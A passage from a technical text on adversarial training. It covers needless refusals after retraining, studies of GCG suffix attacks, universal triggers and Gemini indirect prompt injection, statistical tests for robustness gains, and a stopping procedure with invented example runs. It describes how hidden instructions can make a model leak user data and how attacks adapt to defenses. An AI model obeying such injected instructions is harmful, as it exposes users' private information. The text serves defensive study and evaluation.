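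The main side effect of retraining is needless refusal. A model that has learned to refuse prompts of a certain style may also refuse harmless requests written in that style. Attacks are usually rare, so even a small increase in needless refusals can outweigh the benefit. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are attacks. If retraining cuts successful attacks from five to one but raises needless refusals from 1% to 3%, it stops four more attacks and refuses about 200 more legitimate requests. A defender can reduce this effect by adding harmless prompts that resemble the attacks to the training data, paired with helpful answers. Counting refusals on a separate set of such prompts measures the effect.

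Google DeepMind's experience suggests that some side effects of adversarial training are avoidable. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how the company attacked Gemini 2.0 and used what it learned to improve Gemini 2.5, partly through adversarial fine-tuning. They report that such training can make a model harder to attack without a noticeable loss on other tasks, contrary to a common view that it always makes models worse. However, the company was assessing its own product, and performance on other tasks is a broader measure than the rate of needless refusals.

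### How robustness grows over many rounds

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, repeated the full cycle of attack and retraining many times. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as recognizing spam. The main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose a short string of text to append to the input. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

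On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. By then, the pool held only 1,000 adversarial examples, compared with the 20,000 clean ones used to build the classifier. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Performance on clean data usually stayed the same or improved. The experiment doesn't measure needless refusals, because these classifiers can't refuse requests.

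This result is far better than the one against Mal-D2GAN, even though the attacker adapted in both cases. One likely reason is that Howe and colleagues' defender also kept adapting. Each round's examples were generated against the current model, so they exposed weaknesses that the previous round had left. Howe and colleagues' attacker also used a fixed method, whereas a generator can learn a new strategy for each detector. The examples were generated with white-box access to the target, so the results don't show how well training on a collection of transferred prompts would work.

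Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round used more. Any advantage they had at the start persisted but didn't grow. Before adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. On the spam task, one model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than another with 124 million.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, found much slower progress. A universal trigger is a short phrase that changes a model's answer on many different inputs. They attacked a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, using three-word triggers placed before negative reviews. In each round, they found new triggers for the current model and retrained it on reviews that contained triggers. The table shows the results, assuming that the 20-round runs also kept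 the original reviews in the training data:

| Training data | Rounds | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 0 | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on 60% of them | 20 | 82.9% | 23.1% |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on 60% of them | 100 | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on all of them | 20 | 78.7% | 17.1% |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on all of them | 100 | 78.0% | 32.9% |
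| Only reviews with triggers | 100 | 83.9% | 48.8% |

With triggers on 60% of the reviews, the first 20 rounds added about 20 points of accuracy under attack and the next 80 added about 10, so the average gain per round fell from about one point to about an eighth of a point. With triggers on all reviews, the gain per round fell from 0.7 to 0.2 points. Across the settings tested, accuracy under attack after 20 rounds ranged from 11.4% to 23.1%. It fluctuated considerably between rounds, so small differences between rows mean little.

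Training only on reviews with triggers gave the best result on both measures. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's image classifier, by contrast, lost accuracy on clean images when every training image was adversarial. Arockiaraj and colleagues suggest that the triggers made the training data more diverse, but the underlying reviews stayed the same throughout. Even the best model misclassified more than half of the attacked reviews after 100 rounds.

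Howe and colleagues optimized a separate piece of text for each of the 200 new examples in a round, while a universal trigger repeats the same few words across many reviews. A hundred rounds of triggers may therefore contain less variety than five rounds of individual attacks, which could explain the gap between the two studies. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

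### When the attacker changes the attack

In Howe and colleagues' experiments, robustness to one attack carried over to some new attacks. Models trained on GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds text in the same place, and this resistance was still growing when training ended. Training on a weak attack helped less against a strong one. Training on random strings lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models less.

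Robustness depended heavily on where the attack placed the added text. All of the training examples had it at the end of the input. When the attack inserted it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attack placed it at the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted, although the researchers ran this computationally demanding test with only one random seed. More training rounds with the text at the end would be an inefficient fix, and a few examples with it at the beginning would probably help more.

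Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with defenses for Gemini, many of which did well on a fixed set of attacks but failed after small changes to those attacks. Google DeepMind therefore runs attacks that adapt to each defense, and repeats them on past, current and future versions of the model. The tests check whether a hidden instruction can make Gemini pass on a user's private information. They cover the model alone, so safeguards in Google's products could stop some attacks that succeed in the tests. Shi and colleagues also found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, because they may follow the attacker's instructions better too.

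Attackers can also keep the same method and use more computation. In one spam test, Howe and colleagues let the attacker use, for each input, one millionth of the computation that had gone into pretraining the model. The attack succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% afterwards. That training used only ten times as much computation as an attack on a single input. But however robust the model became, the attack's success rate kept rising smoothly as the attacker used more computation.

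To compare the two sides, the researchers measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, A, as the defender's training computation, D, increases. The relationship was roughly

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If the exponent s were 0.5, a defender who quadrupled the training computation would only double the computation an attacker needs. The exponent was below 1 for every model size tested, so an attacker who matches each increase in the defender's computation gradually gains an advantage. The exponent was even lower when the attacker switched to a new attack or moved the added text.

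Larger models shifted the balance between attack and defense in the defender's favor, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually take more compute than defense if the trend continues. This extrapolates from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters and assumes that the attacker keeps using the attack the model was trained on. That assumption can easily fail, and the defense did not hold against text at the beginning of the input.

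## Deciding when to stop adding adversarial data

Every round of attack and retraining takes computing time, so a defender needs a rule for when to stop. The obvious signal is a plateau in robust accuracy, though a plateau can also mean that the test can't show further improvement, and the score can rise without the model becoming more robust. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that many evaluations of defenses still lack rigor, even for small changes to images, the field's simplest case.

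### Testing on familiar substitutes

Accuracy on examples from the training substitutes tends to climb quickly and then flatten near its maximum, which shows only that the target has learned those examples. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness. Testing on examples from the same substitutes is likely to overestimate it too.

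Held-out substitutes fix this only if they are varied enough. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) attacked an undefended vision transformer, ViT-S/16, using a method that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. Examples crafted on a ResNet-50 fooled it 12.06% of the time, while examples crafted on another transformer fooled it 87.76% of the time. A defender who held out only convolutional networks would have thought this model fairly safe.

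The held-out group also needs robust models. Djilani and colleagues attacked a highly robust Swin-L transformer with examples crafted on two versions of the same substitute architecture. The success rate was 0.53% with the ordinary version and 8.16% with the robust one. A rate of 0.53% leaves almost nothing for retraining to improve, so the score has to level off.

This may have affected one of their own conclusions. They report that the best defenses have reached a plateau against black-box attacks, and that larger versions of the same networks do no better. But the attacks that relied on transfer alone all used ordinary substitutes, and they succeeded less than 1.2% of the time against these networks. Part of the plateau may be real, because the success rate of Square, a query attack that needs no substitute, also stayed between 8.56% and 8.9%.

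Testing only on fixed prompts can also overstate the robustness of language models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defenses against hidden instructions and found that several with low attack success on fixed prompts failed up to 50.0% of the time against attacks adapted to them. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases selected as vulnerable and the fixed ones on all 420.

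If the defender keeps using results from a held-out group of substitutes to choose new training substitutes, the target model gradually becomes tuned to that group, which makes the group a less reliable test of robustness. It is safer to keep a second group for one final test.

### Gradients that mislead the test

Gradient masking can make a white-box score rise or level off at a high value while the target stays vulnerable. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. The table shows the accuracy of two of them:

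| Training run | Ten-step PGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A defender who tested only with PGD would have kept the second network, which is about half as robust as the first. Seven of ten runs at these settings had this problem, but none did with batches twice as large.

Training on fixed examples removes much of the cause of masking, but it can still appear if some of the examples come from the target itself. The basic check is to compare attacks. A white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a transfer or query attack because it has more information. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of object detectors, treats a white-box attack succeeding less often as the primary sign of masking. Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because an average can hide a few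 images on which only the weaker attack succeeds.

Other checks look at the gradients directly, and each covers only some kinds of masking:

- **Gradient size.** *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting ballots whose gradients were zero because of the limits of computer arithmetic. A modified loss function restored a usable attack.
- **Actual slope.** *DRIFT* (2025) moves the input a tiny distance in a random direction and compares the change in loss with the change the gradient predicts. This can confirm that the gradient is correct near the input, but a loss that bends further out, as in one-step adversarial training, could still pass.
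- **Convergence.** Li and colleagues estimate how much more loss the attack could gain from its final point. A high value means that the attack got stuck. *Auto-ART* used this measure to flag 11 of 12 configurations known to mask their gradients, too few cases to give a precise detection rate.

### Attacks that are too weak

Even when gradients aren't masked, a weak attack misses some of a model's errors. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. Djilani and colleagues did this for nine transfer attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The success rate of TI-FGSM changed the most, rising from 15.61% to 17.61% with twice as many steps and to 18.69% with five times as many. Increases of this size matter to a defender looking for gains of one percentage point. Djilani and colleagues call such effects negligible,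 which is fair when the same attacks succeed over 70% of the time on an undefended network.

More steps can also make examples fit the substitute too closely, so the defender should use the number of steps that produces the most transferable examples. The best attack also depends on the target. In Yu and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50 substitute, the LinBP attack beat SGM against DenseNet-121, a convolutional network (92.88% against 84.62%), but lost to it against ViT-S/16 (15.16% against 21.58%).

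Two simple tests can expose a broken attack. The attack's success rate should rise as ε grows, and at ε = 0.5 the model's accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, because the attacker can then turn any image solid gray. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds a test that alters the classifier so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then checks whether the attack finds it. This test could have revealed weak evaluations in 11 of 13 published defenses that other researchers later broke.

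Language models lack such a convenient check because their attackers have no agreed perturbation limit. Rando and colleagues also note that people still find worse failures by hand than automated attacks do. A flat score under an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence that robustness has stopped improving in a language model than in an image classifier.

### Averages that hide the worst case

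Suppose attacks A and B fool a target on the same 20 of 100 images, and retraining then stops A on ten of them. Average accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, yet every one of the 20 images is still vulnerable to B. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as correct only if the target withstands every attack on it:

$$\text{Per-image robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a}\ \text{correct}(a, x_i)$$

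Here correct(a, x) is 1 if the target classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise.

Attack success can also vary greatly between images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for weak points by planting them. They picked 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, ones close to a decision boundary, and gave each the label of the most likely wrong class. After adversarial training, they checked whether a change within 8/255 could bring back the original label. They counted only images whose false label the network had learned:

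| Adversarial training method | Attack success on ordinary images | Original label restored |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with PGD | 36.82% | 91.10% |
| MART, which emphasizes misclassified images | 35.49% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 64.29% |

With standard training, robust accuracy was 51.31%, close to the 49.43% of a network trained without the planted labels. Pushing a mislabeled image back to its true class is probably easier than fooling the network on an ordinary one, so the two columns measure different things and the ranking is more informative. TRADES looks slightly worst on ordinary images and clearly best on the planted ones, so two versions of a target with the same average can differ in how weak their weakest points are.

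### Is a gain of 0.6 points real?

In the 2017 ImageNet experiment, adding a third substitute lowered the worst transfer error from 34.0% to 33.4%, measured on 10,000 images. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.340 \times 0.660}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.334 \times 0.666}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0067$$

or 0.67 points. The gain is smaller than its own standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.9. These figures don't establish that the third substitute helped, and Tramèr and colleagues themselves called it "only a minor gain". With independent samples, it would take about 48,000 images for a difference of 0.6 points to reach 1.96 standard errors.

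The loss of clean accuracy is better established. The error on clean images also changed by 0.6 points, from 23.6% to 24.2%, but this was measured on the full test set. If that set is ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error of the difference is 0.27 points, less than half the difference itself.

A paired comparison is sharper because both networks face the same images. Some images are hard for both and some are easy for both, and these say nothing about which network is better. Only images on which exactly one network fails matter. If the old network alone fails on b of n images and the new one alone fails on c, the gain d and its standard error are

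$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

A gain of 0.6 points on 10,000 images means that b − c = 60, but the error depends on b + c:

| Images on which exactly one network fails | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,470, if errors are independent | 0.67 points | −0.7 to 1.9 |
| About 2,240 | 0.47 points | −0.3 to 1.5 |
| 800 | 0.28 points | 0.05 to 1.15 |

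The middle row follows a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared many pairs of language models on the same questions. Networks as similar as the two from 2017 may disagree less often than this rule predicts. We can't check this from the published averages, because two averages are not enough to reconstruct a paired standard error (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance and encourages researchers to publish the paired figures. Some robustness studies, including the data-scaling study by Zimmerli and colleagues, publish no error bars.

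Several adversarial versions of one image are not independent tests, so a defender should combine them into one result per image before doing the calculation. Repeated comparisons also raise the chance of a false alarm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten models in 45 pairs using McNemar's test, which relies on the same counts b and c. The study divided the usual 0.05 threshold by 45. The interval accounts only for the choice of test images. Retraining from another random seed might change the result by more, and measuring that change requires repeated training runs.

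To show saturation, the whole interval has to lie below the smallest gain worth having. The 2017 interval includes zero, so the difference could be noise, but it also includes a gain of 1.5 points, which some defenders would want. It therefore doesn't show saturation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same logic and fixes its equivalence bounds in advance, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result.

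### A stopping procedure

The defender makes the first three decisions before any retraining:

1. Choose the test images, the attacks and ε. Craft test examples on a fixed group of held-out substitutes that includes robust models and several architectures. Keep a second group for the final test.
2. Set three numbers: the smallest gain worth having (g), the lowest acceptable clean accuracy, and the data budget, as a cap on examples or computing cost.
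3. Measure the target's clean accuracy and its per-image robust accuracy.

Each round then runs as follows:

4. If another round would exceed the data budget, stop and record that the budget ran out.
5. Rank the candidate substitutes again on the current target, and craft training examples on the best set.
6. Retrain a copy of the target. If its clean accuracy is below the floor, discard it and either lower the adversarial share or stop.
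7. Compare the copy with the current target image by image, and calculate the gain and its 95% interval.
8. If the whole interval is above g, keep the copy and return to step 4. If the interval includes g, add test images or training seeds and repeat step 7. If the whole interval is below g, go to step 9.
9. Double the attack's steps, run a gradient-free attack and test on the second held-out group. If the gain is still below g, stop and record saturation. If not, fix the test and measure again.

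The test stays the same from round to round, even though the ranking changes, so that changes in the score can't come from changes in the test. The minimum acceptable clean accuracy depends on how common attacks are. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are very rare and mistakes on them do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

### Two invented runs

The following numbers are invented. Both defenders test on 10,000 images, want gains of at least one point per round and require 92% clean accuracy. Their targets start at 40.0% robust and 95.0% clean accuracy, and each round uses 100,000 new adversarial examples. The first defender can afford 800,000 examples:

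| Round | Images gained | Images lost | Gain in points (95% interval) | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 600 | 20.0 (19.0 to 21.0) | 60.0% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | 6.0 (5.3 to 6.7) | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 500 | 300 | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.6) | 68.0% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 220 | 200 | 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | 68.2% | 93.3% |

In round 4, the whole interval is below one point. The defender repeats the round from two other seeds and measures gains of 0.5 and −0.1 points. Stronger attacks and the second held-out group give similar results, so the defender records saturation with half the data budget unused. Correcting for four comparisons would widen each interval by about a quarter and wouldn't change any decision. Since round 4 gained almost nothing and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points, the defender keeps the network from round 3.

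The second defender can afford only 400,000 examples:

| Round | Images gained | Images lost | Gain in points (95% interval) | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 600 | 12.0 (11.1 to 12.9) | 52.0% | 94.6% |
| 2 | 1,300 | 500 | 8.0 (7.2 to 8.8) | 60.0% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 400 | 6.0 (5.3 to 6.7) | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 850 | 350 | 5.0 (4.3 to 5.7) | 71.0% | 93.9% |

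The gains are shrinking, but the last one is still far above one percentage point. The data budget ran out before robustness stopped improving, so reporting 71.0% as the method's limit would be a mistake.

### What to change next

After saturation, more of the same examples won't help. The error rates that reveal the cause also point to the remedy:

| Where the error rate is still high | What to change |
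|---|---|
| On the training examples themselves | Use a larger model |
| On new images attacked through the training substitutes | Add new photographs or generated images |
| Only on held-out substitutes | Add a new kind of substitute or attack |
| Only under white-box attack | Switch to online training |

Suppose the first defender's target misclassifies 4% of its training examples, 7% of new images attacked through the same substitutes, and 32% of images attacked through held-out substitutes. A larger model or more photographs could remove only a small part of that 32%. The defender should find which held-out substitutes cause the errors and add others of the same kind to training, but the held-out models themselves must stay out.

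When robustness stops improving, a larger model is a poor first thing to try unless the training error is high. Djilani and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with a much larger WideResNet-50-2, both adversarially trained. With the larger model, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 50.53% to 42.87%, but the success rate of LGV, a transfer attack, rose from 2.27% to 2.58%. Before adding new images, the defender should rule out robust overfitting by going back to the version of the model with the highest robust accuracy on validation images.

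The second defender has no reason to change the method yet. At the latest rate, each additional point takes about 20,000 examples, so the defender has to decide whether a point justifies generating that many. If it does, the defender can add more examples or use less computation on each one, for instance by taking fewer attack steps, as long as the examples still fool the target.

According to PubDef's formula for computation, crafting examples on ten substitutes and training for 50 epochs takes as much computation as 50 epochs of online adversarial training. With more than ten substitutes, online training takes less. It also protects against white-box attacks, though it usually reduces clean accuracy more.
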